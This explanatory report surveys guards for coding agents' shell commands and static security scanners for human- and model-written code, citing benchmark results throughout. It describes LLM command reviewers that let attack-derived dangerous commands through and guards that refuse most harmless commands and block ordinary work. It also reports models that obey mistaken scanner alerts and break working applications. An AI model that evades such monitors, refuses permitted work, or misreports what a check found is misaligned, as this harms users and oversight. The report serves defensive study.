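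The reviewer released many dangerous commands even though its instructions told it to block when in doubt. Liu and colleagues suggest this happened because the same model, Qwen3-Coder, wrote and reviewed the commands, so it may have been less likely to flag attacks phrased in its own style. They didn't try a reviewer from a different model family, so this remains a guess. Two safety models from other companies, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, did worse when they judged the same commands alone, leaving harm at about 70%, but their makers designed them to screen text rather than shell commands.

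Another possible explanation is that some of the "attacks" were not very dangerous to run. Guo and colleagues started with 25 risky scenarios in Python, each with 30 test cases. They used GPT-4 to translate the cases into Bash and dropped five scenarios that didn't carry over, which left 600 Bash cases. They label nine of the original scenarios as "buggy code", so at least four of the remaining 20 are of this kind. One such program checks internet addresses badly, which would be a weakness in a finished product, but running it once damages nothing. Another scenario only monitors how busy the machine is. A sensible reviewer might allow a command like that, but it would still count as harm under Liu and colleagues' measure.

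A separate study, *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), gives some support to this explanation. It used the Python part of RedCode to test a rule-based checker, which flagged 333 programs that an agent was about to run. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, including all 24 in the "unsafe deserialization" scenario and all 14 that monitored the system. RedCode is still useful for testing whether a guard notices suspicious code, but the 37.33% and 52.50% figures are better for comparing guards than for estimating real damage.

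Granite Guardian had the lowest harm rate, 26.33%, because it refused 72% of the commands. In the tests on unfamiliar collections, it also refused more than half of the safe commands.

### The effect on ordinary work

A guard that blocks harmless commands can stop an agent from finishing its task. Liu and colleagues measured this with 300 everyday tasks, such as counting the different browsers in a web server's log. The agent had up to five turns for each task, so it could try another command after a refusal.

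With no guard, the agent completed 196 of the 300 tasks. It completed 193 with static CARE, which refused 16 commands in total, and 196 with full CARE, which refused four. The agent usually found another way after a refusal, so these refusals had little effect on the number of tasks it completed. When Qwen3-Coder judged every command, it refused 176 and the agent completed only 173 tasks. Granite Guardian refused 529, and the agent completed 148 tasks.

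The reviewer therefore improved results on ordinary work but worsened them in the test with attack prompts. Liu and colleagues recommend full CARE where harmless work matters most, and the static version for users who would rather accept more false alarms than let an attack through. The tasks in this test took the agent fewer than two turns on average, whereas a real coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls, which create many more chances for a false alarm.

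### Other tests of command checkers

Other published results are hard to compare with CARE's because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules for AgentSpec. The model saw 75 of RedCode's 750 Python cases and wrote 25 rules, which caught 87.26% of the risky programs in the remaining cases. Checking a program took 2.83 ms on average. Some rules fit the examples too closely. For instance, a rule against deleting important system files might recognize only the files in its examples. The RedCode test had no matching set of harmless programs, so it can't measure false positives, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

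*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker with 170 rules and four possible verdicts: allow, warn, block or send for review. It gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that Yang compiled. This accuracy figure counts both missed dangers and false alarms as errors, so it can't be compared with CARE's recall. After Yang improved the rules, the checker was right in 96.7% of 630 more scenarios, but Yang acknowledges that this doesn't count as a test on unseen cases.

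Yang's results also show that a score can easily rise without any improvement in safety. Adding four rules that recognize invented web addresses in the 300 scenarios raised accuracy from 95.0% to 97.0%. Those rules would be useless outside the benchmark, so Yang leaves them out of the main result.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) tests a static check for invalid commands, a simpler problem than detecting dangerous ones. An agent might invent a program that isn't installed, or give a real program an option it doesn't accept. On a test set of 9,930 commands for 482 programs, the check caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. All 198 false alarms occurred because the checker had failed to extract an option that the program accepts. When the checker withheld judgment on the most ambiguous kind of option, it wrongly flagged only 7.0% of valid commands and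 still caught the same share of invalid ones.

The design in *Look Before You Leap* blocks a command only when an exact check fails, which catches half of the invalid commands with no false alarms. Suspicious options are less certain evidence of an error, so they produce a warning but the command can still run. This works well because there is a definite answer to whether a program accepts an option, but it is harder to determine whether a command is dangerous.

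Rashidi cites a study of 1,709 simple public denylists that found 69.0% to 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the type of weakness.

### Benchmark commands and the commands agents run

Many benchmark commands are single lines with one purpose, but agents tend to write longer commands. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) recorded how agents based on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used the shell on two sets of workplace tasks, including some coding. Between 88% and 97% of their shell calls used a pipe, a loop, several lines or another way of building a more complex command. The median call contained between 1.5 and 4 commands, depending on the tasks and on which other tools the agent had. For document-heavy work, the median call was 5 to 16 lines long, often because the agent had put a whole program inside the shell command.

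Long calls are likely to be harder for CARE for two reasons. A bash parser can treat a program in another language as a block of text, so CARE may detect little of what that program does. CARE also uses the highest path, pattern and structure scores it finds anywhere in the call. Extra commands can raise these scores but never lower them, which should cause more false alarms on long calls. Liu and colleagues didn't measure the effect of length separately.

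Agents also use a few programs much more often than the rest. *FACET* (2026) analyzed 39,136 shell commands from successful runs on terminal tasks, and three programs, `cat`, `python3` and `ls`, made up 69.5% of them. These names indicate little about a command's risk, because `cat` can read a file or, with a redirection, create or overwrite one, and `python3` can do almost anything.

Agents also use many less common programs. In *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), they used more than 720 different Linux commands over 11,255 runs, including specialist tools for managing databases and disk volumes. CARE's list has about 250 names, so at least 470 of those commands would get the default score for an unknown program and would normally run.

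Agents also routinely run commands that look risky. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) counted 153,496 commands that agents used to change something or run a program. Of these, 7.0% were `chmod`, which changes who may read, write or run a file, and 3.0% were `rm`, which deletes files. The agents were working on tasks designed to train models, so the proportions may differ on a developer's own computer. CARE gives `chmod` the same base score as `sudo`, which is high enough to block the command unless one of CARE's rules for `chmod` puts it in a safer class.

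## How do code scanners work, and how many flaws do they find in human-written software?

A command checker can't determine what `python3 app.py` will do, but a code scanner can examine `app.py` itself. Scanners differ in how much of the program they analyze, and the example below shows why that matters. The code is part of a website built with Flask, a Python framework. A visitor enters a server's name, and the site tests whether that server responds.

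```python
@app.route("/check")
def check():
    host = request.args.get("host")
    os.system("ping -c 1 " + host)
    return "done"
```

The third line stores whatever the visitor entered, and the fourth passes a line of text to the shell. If the visitor enters `example.com`, the shell runs `ping -c 1 example.com`, as the programmer intended. If the visitor enters `example.com; rm -rf *`, the shell also runs a second command, which deletes the website's files. This flaw is called command injection.

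### Three depths of analysis

The simplest rule flags every call to `os.system`. Bandit, a free scanner for Python, works much like this. It parses each file into a syntax tree and compares the calls in the tree with a list of risky functions. The rule catches the flaw in the handler, but it also flags `os.system("date")`, which always runs the same harmless command, so Bandit gives fixed-text commands a lower severity. Such a rule misses the flaw if the programmer reaches the shell through an outside library whose functions aren't on the list.

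A pattern rule also checks the arguments. In Semgrep, a rule contains a pattern that resembles the code it should match, with three dots for the parts that can vary. The pattern `os.system(...)`, with an exception for `os.system("...")`, flags every call except those with fixed text. Semgrep can also work out some values in advance, which *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) lists as constant propagation. If a program stores `"date"` in a variable and passes the variable to the shell, Semgrep can still treat the command as fixed.

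The pattern rule raises a false alarm if the programmer has made the input safe, for example by writing `"ping -c 1 " + shlex.quote(host)`, because the argument still varies. The standard Python function `shlex.quote` quotes the visitor's entry so that the shell treats it as one piece of text and won't run a second command. The rule can also miss a real flaw. If the handler writes the visitor's entry into a script called `job.sh` and then calls `os.system("sh job.sh")`, the pattern rule passes the call because its argument is fixed text. The cruder linter rule would have flagged it.

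Data-flow analysis, also called taint analysis, traces where the argument came from. Its rules list sources, where outside data enters the program, sinks, where that data could do harm, and sanitizers, which make it safe. It handles the example as follows:

1. `request.args.get("host")` is a source, so the analyzer marks `host` as tainted.
2. The program joins `host` to some fixed text, so the analyzer marks the combined text as tainted too.
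3. The tainted text reaches `os.system`, which is a sink, without passing through a sanitizer. The analyzer reports a flaw.

If the programmer adds `shlex.quote`, the analyzer removes the mark and reports nothing.

CodeQL, GitHub's scanner, is built for this kind of analysis. It turns the source code into a database that includes graphs of how data moves, then runs queries on it (*Security of LLM-generated Code*, 2026). A query for command injection searches for every path from a source to a sink with no sanitizer in between. Pysa, one of the scanners *SAGA* (2026) compares with its own, also follows data through Python programs. Semgrep has taint rules too, but in the free version that Tang and colleagues tested, they follow data only within a single file. If the handler passed `host` to a function in another file and that function called the shell, those rules would not follow it to the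 shell call.

Data-flow analysis gives a false alarm when it doesn't recognize a safety check. For example, the handler might first call the programmer's own function `is_known_host(host)` and stop unless the server is on an approved list. The analyzer will probably still treat `host` as dangerous unless someone adds that function to the rules. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a login function passes the visitor's input to `filter_by()`. This looks like a way to alter the database query, but the underlying library keeps the input separate from the query. The paper also cites a report by Ghost Security in which 99.5% of command-injection warnings in Flask applications were false.

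An analyzer can miss a flaw when data leaves the program and comes back. One handler might save `host` in a database, and a nightly job might read it and pass it to the shell. The analyzer can treat everything in the database as tainted, but then it will flag a lot of harmless code.

The list of sanitizers can also include operations that don't make input safe. *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined a CodeQL rule that looked for visitors' input in file paths but treated the input as safe after any kind of check. A program might delete every `../`, which leads to the parent folder, from the path a visitor enters. But the deletion can join the surrounding characters into a new `../`, so the visitor can still reach files outside the permitted folder, and the rule would not report the flaw.

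### The cost in time

Deeper analysis usually takes longer. Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Static Analysis Tools for Secure Code Review*, timed five free scanners on changes to C and C++ programs. Flawfinder, which looks for risky function calls and doesn't need to compile the program, took 20 seconds on average, while CodeQL, which analyzes code more deeply, took nearly six minutes. Other factors also affect speed, since Cppcheck took 45 minutes despite its fairly light analysis.

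In Li and colleagues' tests on Java programs, a scanner that matches keywords took less than 10 seconds on programs of up to 50,000 lines. CodeQL averaged 193 seconds, and its times rose steeply for larger programs. Semgrep averaged 267 seconds and took 230 seconds even on programs of fewer than 500 lines. Li and colleagues explain that Semgrep's running time depends on the number of rules rather than the size of the program.

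Some scans are very slow. Tang and colleagues found that two CodeQL queries, which work out the range of values a number can take, could use up a 12-hour time limit by themselves.

A developer can therefore run a few linter or pattern rules each time an agent edits a file, as Monperrus's Semgrep hook checks each command against one rule. A full data-flow scan works better at the end of a task or before the code is merged into the main project.

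### Recall on known flaws

According to *QASecClaw* (2026), most scanners report suspicious patterns at the risk of false alarms, to avoid missing real vulnerabilities. Researchers who test them on real software still find that they miss most known flaws, or at least a large share.

A typical test of a scanner starts with a flaw that developers have already found and fixed. The fix shows which functions contained the flaw. Researchers run the scanner on the version before the fix and check whether it flags any of those functions.

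*How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (Habib and Pradel, 2018) tested Infer, Error Prone and SpotBugs on 594 known bugs from 15 Java projects. These were ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. The three tools found 4.5% of them, or about 27, according to *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019). The 2019 paper tested SpotBugs on bugs confined to a single statement. SpotBugs found about 12% of these, and with every low-confidence warning switched on, it produced more than 200 million warnings.

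Results for security flaws are better but vary widely. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) tested five free analyzers and a commercial one on 192 known vulnerabilities in 27 C and C++ projects. Li and colleagues ran seven free tools on 165 Java vulnerabilities. Charoenwet and colleagues studied code review, where developers check a change before accepting it. They collected 815 changes that had contributed to 319 vulnerabilities and identified a vulnerable function in 697 of those changes.

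The table shows the share of flaws found under two definitions. The looser one counts any warning in a vulnerable function, and the stricter one also requires the warning to name the right kind of flaw.

| Study | Best single tool, any warning | Best single tool, right kind | Several tools, any warning | Several tools, right kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipp and colleagues (C and C++) | 53% | 30% | 70% | 43% |
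| Li and colleagues (Java) | 28% | 13% | – | 27% |
| Charoenwet and colleagues (C and C++) | 52% | 38% | 78% | – |

Part of the gap between the Java and C results comes from scoring. Li and colleagues checked by hand that each warning named the specific weakness, while in the other two studies a warning only had to match a broad class of weaknesses. A single Java library, jackson-databind, accounts for 38 of the 165 flaws, and none of the seven tools found any of them. Without that library, the best tool's recall would rise from 12.7% to 16.5%.

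Tools that analyze code more deeply didn't reliably find more flaws. The best Java tool, Horusec, searches for text patterns, and it found 21 flaws while CodeQL found 11. In the study by Lipp and colleagues, Flawfinder had about the same recall as CodeQL under both definitions in the table. The comparison with Flawfinder is unfair to CodeQL, which ran for more than two weeks on a group of programs called Binutils without producing results. Lipp and colleagues counted all 59 vulnerabilities in Binutils as misses.

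The quality of the rules seems to matter more than their number. All seven Java tools missed the same 117 flaws, and only three of these had no matching rule in any tool. Another 24 were hard for any static analyzer to find, such as flaws that let an input use up all of a program's memory. For the other 90, at least one tool had a matching rule that was too weak. CodeQL had 1,065 rules, more than the other six tools combined, but found only 7.9% of the flaws that its rules were supposed to cover.

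### Warnings that have nothing to do with the flaw

A scanner that gives many warnings will sometimes flag a vulnerable function by chance. Charoenwet and colleagues examined 400 warnings in vulnerable functions. Only 7% concerned both the right line and the actual vulnerability, 17% were partly relevant, and 76% were unrelated. The 52% and 78% in the table therefore overstate how well scanners detect vulnerabilities.

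Another way to test whether a warning concerned the flaw is to scan the program again after the fix and see if the warning disappears. In Li and colleagues' study, SpotBugs with a security add-on found 17 flaws but gave the same warning after the fix for 16 of them. CodeQL did so for 5 of 11, and Horusec for 6 of 21.

Tang and colleagues did this on a much larger scale in 2026, with 10,000 vulnerable and 10,000 fixed versions of C and C++ code from 1,116 projects. They tested three releases of CodeQL, three of Infer and one of Semgrep, and counted the warnings in the files that each fix had changed. They calculated how often a randomly chosen vulnerable version would have more warnings than a randomly chosen fixed one, counting ties as half. The seven setups scored between 49.5% and 52.6%, and guessing would score 50%.

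This is a harsh test, because the two versions often differ by only a few lines, and a warning that remains after the fix may concern another real problem. Still, it shows that the number of warnings in a file is almost useless for telling whether a particular flaw is present. Tang and colleagues also examined cases where a tool's score had dropped sharply between years. In these cases, only 6 of 39 CodeQL warnings and 2 of 620 Infer warnings flagged a line that the fix had changed.

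F1 was misleading in this study too. Newer CodeQL releases had more than double the F1 of the oldest one, but mainly because they gave more warnings on both vulnerable and fixed code. Semgrep had the highest F1, 0.478, but a single general-purpose rule produced 63% of the warnings that counted towards its score. Every Semgrep run reported success, although 79% had parsing errors or timeouts in their logs. A harness that checked only for reported success would accept these incomplete scans as complete.

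### Why scores on synthetic tests are higher

Many published scores come from synthetic test suites, collections of small programs with deliberately added flaws. Lipp and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which Infer found 79% of the flaws in one such suite. Li and colleagues ran their seven tools on both kinds of test. The synthetic suite, the OWASP Benchmark, has 2,740 cases, of which 1,415 are vulnerable.

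| Tool | F1 on the synthetic suite | Real vulnerabilities found, out of 165 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 84.4% | 1 |
| SpotBugs with security add-on | 82.8% | 17 |
| Semgrep | 79.8% | 9 |
| CodeQL | 49.0% | 11 |
| Horusec | 29.7% | 21 |
| SonarQube | 27.0% | 9 |
| Insider | 13.9% | 4 |

The two columns measure slightly different things, but the tool with the best synthetic score found only one real vulnerability, and the tool that found the most ranked fifth on the synthetic suite. A developer who chose a scanner by its synthetic score could easily pick the one worst at finding real vulnerabilities.

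Li and colleagues compare two flaws of the same type to explain the gap. In the synthetic one, the program reads a value from a cookie, adds it to a folder name and opens the file, all within a few lines. In the real one (CVE-2018-9159), one method cleans a path incompletely and stores it in an object, and a different method later uses that path to fetch a file. To find the real flaw, an analyzer must connect the two methods through the object and recognize that the cleaning was inadequate, two steps that synthetic cases rarely require.

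The length of the code also affects how many flaws scanners find. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reported that CodeQL found 34% of the flaws in short samples of model-written code and Semgrep found 54%, well above their results on real Java projects. But short code doesn't help if it leaves out information the analyzer needs. *Can LLM Prompting Serve as a Proxy for Static Analysis* (2024) found that static analysis caught only 6.3% of command injections in partial code. NIST (2023), the US standards agency, concluded from a long-running evaluation that results vary greatly with the test cases, the type of bug and its complexity.

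Pellew and Raza labelled 676 vulnerabilities by hand in 26 small Python web applications that people had written to teach security, a compromise between synthetic and real code. With default settings, Semgrep found 17.5% of them, the commercial scanner Snyk 16.7% and SonarQube 6.5%. Even for command injection, the flaw in the example at the start of this section, rule-based tools found only 24%. Pellew and Raza sell one of the other scanners in the comparison, so they have a reason to want rule-based tools to do badly, but they have published their labels and the tools' full output. They also count missing logins as flaws even where the teaching application omits them by design, which probably lowers the scores.

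Language models did better in the same test. The best general-purpose model, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, found about half of the vulnerabilities, although it may have seen these public applications in training. In a much smaller test, *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) ran the free edition of Semgrep on four WordPress plugins with known vulnerabilities. Semgrep found none of the four, and a method based on language models found three.

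### Running several tools together

Different scanners tend to find different flaws, so the combinations in the first table have higher recall than any single tool. In the Java study, no vulnerability was found by all four of the best tools.

Combining scanners gives developers much more code to check. In Lipp and colleagues' study, the best combination of five tools found 34 more vulnerabilities than the commercial analyzer alone, but it also flagged an extra 15% of the 55,203 functions in the test programs. A developer would have had about 8,300 more functions to check, or roughly 240 for each additional vulnerability. Some of those functions may contain other real problems, but known vulnerabilities affected only 0.4% of all functions. The best combination of free tools found at least as many vulnerabilities as the commercial analyzer.

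The gain is even more doubtful in the Java study. The best four tools together found 45 vulnerabilities, up from 21 for Horusec alone. But for 30 of the 45, at least one tool still gave the warning after the flaw was fixed, compared with 6 of 21 for Horusec. Either way, the warnings disappeared after the fix for only 15 vulnerabilities.

Adding a different kind of check may help more than adding another scanner. Horusec includes a program that checks a project's outside libraries against a list of versions known to be vulnerable. This program found another 49 of the Java vulnerabilities, more than twice as many as Horusec's own rules found. It can only find flaws that someone has already reported, so it can't find a new mistake in code that a person or an agent has just written.

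Scanners can also help a reviewer decide where to look first. Charoenwet and colleagues used warnings to reorder the functions in a code change for a reviewer. When the functions with the most CodeQL warnings per line came first, the reviewer had to read 13% less code before reaching a vulnerable one. The gain is modest, but a warning can help in this way even if it describes the flaw incorrectly.

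### Which flaws scanners find

*Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 static security analyzers. Most of them look for the same well-known problems, such as database queries that a visitor can alter, web pages that run a visitor's code, and programs that write past the end of a block of memory. These flaws suit static analysis because they involve a recognizable operation and data that shouldn't reach it. Only 11.8% of the analyzers were claimed to have found at least one vulnerability that an attacker could exploit.

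Scanners do best on these familiar types, though not consistently. Li and colleagues' seven tools together found all four of the most severe injection flaws in their collection. Pellew and Raza found that rule-based tools could compete with language models only on problems with an obvious textual form, such as a password written into the source code. Even for a familiar type, a rule can miss a flaw when the code varies slightly. Charoenwet and colleagues describe a program that downloaded code over an insecure connection. CodeQL missed the flaw because its rules for this kind of mistake covered programs that use the OpenSSL library, and this program used Windows functions.

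Missing authorization is much harder to detect. Only one of the 38 access-control changes in Charoenwet and colleagues' study received a warning of the right type in a vulnerable function, and the tools in Li and colleagues' study found 3 of 14 such flaws. For example, a handler might delete an invoice when a customer sends its number, without checking that the invoice belongs to that customer. A correct version would contain the same call to delete the invoice. The flaw is the missing check, and the code doesn't specify who may delete which invoice. If a team writes a rule that every handler must call the team's permission function, a scanner can find the handlers that don't, but it can't tell whether the others check for the right permission.

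Scanners have the same problem with errors in business logic. To catch an online shop's mistake of accepting an order for minus three shirts and reducing the bill, a scanner would need to know that quantities must be positive. Finding ordinary bugs often requires this sort of knowledge too. *A Comprehensive Study on Quality Assurance Tools for Java* (2023) found that the tools it tested missed more than 80% of bugs. Of the 30 missed bugs it examined, 19 required knowledge of a specific field. In one, a mathematics library gave the wrong rank for certain matrices because it put some columns in the wrong order, which no general rule about Java code would catch.

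The survey of 246 analyzers identifies insecure configuration as one of the neglected areas. A rule can catch a setting that is nearly always wrong on a public website, such as Flask's debug mode. But making a storage folder public might be correct if it holds a company's logo and disastrous if it holds customer records, and the scanner usually can't tell which it will hold.

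## Do the scanners find the flaws in code that models write?

Code scanners miss most known flaws in human-written software. They might do better on code from language models if models tend to repeat common mistakes that existing rules cover, and Meta's early results seemed to support this. In 2024 the company released Code Shield, a filter that scans a model's code before it reaches the user. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., 2024) reported a recall of 79% and a precision of 96% for its scanner.

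Code Shield works in two passes. The first looks for suspicious patterns and takes up to 60 milliseconds. If it finds one, a more thorough second pass runs, which takes about 300 milliseconds. Around 90% of scans end after the first pass, so most users would hardly notice the delay. The second pass only examines code that the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch flaws that the first pass missed. The tool recognizes about 190 patterns in seven programming languages.

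The 79% and 96% figures come from a small test in which Meta's researchers hand-labelled 50 pieces of model-written code per language and compared the labels with the scanner's output. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) had already reported the same figures for the underlying scanner, so the test used code from models that are now at least three years old.

The test also makes the scanner look better than it is. The models were completing test cases from Meta's own benchmark, which concentrates on obviously insecure practices rather than subtle bugs that depend on a program's logic. If no test case calls for a permission check, the scanner's score doesn't reflect whether it would notice a missing one.

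The benchmark also elicits a lot of insecure code, and a scanner's precision rises with the share of code that is insecure. Suppose 30% of the labelled samples were insecure, close to the rate at which models failed Meta's tests in 2024. The published figures would then imply a false-positive rate of about 1.4%. If only 3% of code in ordinary work were insecure, the same scanner's precision would be about 63%. Wan and colleagues warn that Code Shield won't catch everything and recommend further checks before code ships.

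### Tests with independent labels

Other researchers got much lower figures when they compared scanners with human reviewers or with tests that attack the running program. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an early comparison on code from GitHub Copilot, in which CodeQL found the weakness that each task was designed to provoke in 18.46% of samples and people found it in 73.84%. Even if every CodeQL alert was correct, CodeQL caught only a quarter of the flaws.

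*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) found that each of three scanners missed flaws in 12 to 19 of 44 samples. *CWEval* (2025) gives an example in which a static check flags one insecure program, misses two others that differ only slightly from it, and wrongly flags a secure version.

A scanner can pass about the same share of samples as reviewers do and still misjudge many of them. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, reviewers judged 61% of 1,080 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4o to be secure, and Semgrep passed 60%. The totals were close because Semgrep's misses and false alarms were nearly equal in number, but it was right about only 65% of individual samples. CodeQL's alerts were more informative, since 67% of the samples it flagged were insecure, compared with 39% of all samples.

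CodeQL also missed most of the flaws in code from newer models. *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on solutions that GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 wrote for CWEval's 119 tasks. The tasks cover five programming languages and come with security tests that run the code. CodeQL flagged 33.58% of the insecure cases and 17.95% of the secure ones.

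### Three benchmarks and a range of answers

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, show how much the answer depends on the choice of tasks. They ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs by three open-weight models: DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, and two sizes of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5. They took the tasks from three benchmarks and judged security without using either scanner:

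- SecEvalPlus has 140 short programming tasks, each with tests for whether the program works and whether it is secure. Many of the weaknesses it targets have no recognizable pattern in the code.
- BaxBench asks for the complete server side of a web application, then attacks the running application. Lunghi and colleagues used the 84 tasks that need only a single Python file.
- RiskyPy has 73 tasks, chosen because Bandit or Semgrep flagged a model's solution to each one. A language model judges whether each new program works and is secure.

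The table covers only programs that work. It leaves out the smaller Qwen model on BaxBench, which produced only 12 working applications.

| Benchmark | Model | Share of programs that are insecure | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B | 81.1% | 5.3% | 80.0% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.3% | 5.6% | 83.3% |
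| BaxBench | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |
| BaxBench | Qwen2.5-72B | 61.2% | 41.5% | 68.0% |
| RiskyPy | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B | 58.0% | 81.0% | 61.2% |
| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 56.6% | 80.0% | 60.0% |

A scanner that flagged programs at random would have a precision equal to the share of programs that are insecure, so precision means little until it is compared with that share. On SecEvalPlus, precision was 80.0% for the larger Qwen model, but 81.1% of that model's working programs were insecure, so random flagging would have done about as well.

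Recall on SecEvalPlus was very low. The rates for DeepSeek work out to 215 insecure programs over three runs, and the scanners flagged nine of them.

On BaxBench, DeepSeek produced 166 working applications, 68 of them exploitable. The scanners flagged 57 applications, of which 22 were exploitable, about the same proportion as in the full set, so an alert did not help predict whether an attack would succeed. The Semgrep rule behind the benchmark's most frequent alert probably explains much of this. It warns when a server accepts connections from any network address. BaxBench requires every application to do that so that the tests can reach it, and the alert can therefore appear whether or not the application has a real flaw.

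The high recall on RiskyPy results partly from how its tasks were chosen. The scanners also flagged almost every program. Among DeepSeek's programs, they caught 90 of 96 insecure ones but flagged 99 of 115 secure ones, a false-positive rate of 86%.

The RiskyPy labels are less certain than the others. When two experienced engineers labelled 50 of the programs, they agreed on only 33, mostly because one was stricter. The judge model's labels matched each engineer's on almost three-quarters of the programs. Some of the scanners' false alarms would count as correct under a stricter standard.

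Lunghi and colleagues didn't test CodeQL, which is too slow for the line-by-line feedback they wanted to study. CodeQL's data-flow analysis might have raised the scores, but Le and colleagues' results suggest that CodeQL would still have missed many flaws.

### Checking each edit

A scanner with modest recall could still be useful if the model fixes the flaws the scanner finds. Coding agents have used static checks this way for years, though at first for ordinary errors rather than security. SWE-agent, a research agent from 2024, runs a restricted version of the linter flake8 on each edit. If the edit contains a syntax error or an undefined name, the harness reverts it and the agent tries again. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that this check raised the share of real software issues the agent resolved from 15.0% to 18.0%.

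The agent can safely fix every syntax error that the linter reports, because a syntax error is always a real error. A security alert, however, may be mistaken, and a model that acts on a mistaken alert can break working code.

Lunghi and colleagues tested security alerts as feedback with a method they call Steering, which interrupts the model while it is still writing:

1. Each time the model finishes a line, the harness runs Semgrep on the unfinished program, as long as the code so far is valid Python.
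2. If Semgrep gives an alert, the harness stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
3. The harness adds the alert to the prompt, along with a recommended fix. The prompt instructs the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
4. The model continues from the point of the deletion. If the same alert appears again, the harness deletes the whole program and the model starts over, because an early decision, such as which library to import, may be causing the problem.

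After five rollbacks, the harness lets the model finish without the scanner.

Suppose the model writes a line that reads an XML file with Python's standard parser, which is vulnerable to some malicious files. Semgrep flags the line, the harness removes it, and the model writes a replacement that uses a safer parser. The model hasn't written the rest of the program yet, so nothing else needs to change.

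A variant called Comment puts the alert into the program as a comment instead of into the prompt. Lunghi and colleagues also tested two methods that revise finished programs. In FDSP, the model receives Bandit's report, proposes several fixes and repeats the process until Bandit finds no more issues. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes and rewrites its own program without a scanner.

The table shows the share of DeepSeek's programs that both worked and were secure:

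| Method | RiskyPy | BaxBench | SecEvalPlus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 52.5% | 38.9% | 31.4% |
| Steering | 64.4% | 28.6% | 34.8% |
| Comment | 45.7% | 38.9% | 34.3% |
| FDSP | 66.2% | 2.4% | 31.2% |
| Self-Refine | 63.5% | 37.7% | 31.2% |

On RiskyPy, Steering raised the share of programs that were both secure and working from 52.5% to 64.4%. The share judged secure rose from 54.3% to 77.6%, but the share that worked fell from 96.3% to 82.2%. Self-Refine did almost as well without a scanner, so a model may get most of the gain just by reviewing its own code.

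Steering with the scanner used only 1.7 times as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) as writing the program once, compared with 9.8 times for FDSP and 18.3 times for Self-Refine. But running Semgrep after every line and restarting the model raised the average time from 2 seconds to about 19, slightly longer than FDSP took. An agent that scans only finished edits would avoid much of this delay.

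None of the methods significantly improved either Qwen model on any of the three benchmarks. The larger model has five times as many parameters, but both often removed the flagged code and then failed to write a working replacement. This was most obvious with `eval`, a Python function that executes text as code. Replacing it can mean redesigning part of the program. DeepSeek fixed the problem in 21 of 33 cases and broke none of the programs, while the larger Qwen model fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23.

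Replacing the XML parser is much simpler. On that task, the larger Qwen model fixed nine programs and broke six, while DeepSeek fixed 30 of 99 and broke two. Lunghi and colleagues therefore recommend forwarding only alerts with a clear, local fix. Few rules would qualify, since only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules ever interrupted a model in their tests, and only six did so often enough to judge.

Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash is a small, fast model rather than one of the strongest of late 2026. Stronger models may be better at difficult fixes. They may also make fewer of the obvious mistakes that scanners catch, which would leave less for the alerts to improve.

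### Obeying a mistaken alert

Scanner feedback did the most harm on BaxBench, where Steering lowered the share of applications that were both working and secure from 38.9% to 28.6%. The rule about network addresses caused the drop. A model that follows the alert usually changes the required setting to an address that only programs inside the application's own container can reach, so the application starts but nobody can use it.

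Lunghi and colleagues counted 83 cases in which this alert interrupted a model that had produced a working application without feedback. In 79 of them, the model removed the required setting despite an instruction in the prompt to put the task first. FDSP did even more damage because it rewrote the address in almost every application.

With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that the attacks could exploit fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, largely because the attacks couldn't reach the applications either. A careless evaluator would have counted this drop as progress.

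Human developers tend to ignore alerts they consider mistaken, which at least leaves working code alone. Models don't always do the same, even when instructed to put the task first. Another Semgrep rule warns about programs that fetch a web address supplied while the program is running, which many RiskyPy tasks require. DeepSeek kept the flagged code in 53.4% of these cases. Because the instruction was so unreliable, Lunghi and colleagues recommend removing alerts that conflict with the specification before the model receives them. Somebody must then decide which alerts conflict, and the answer can differ between projects.

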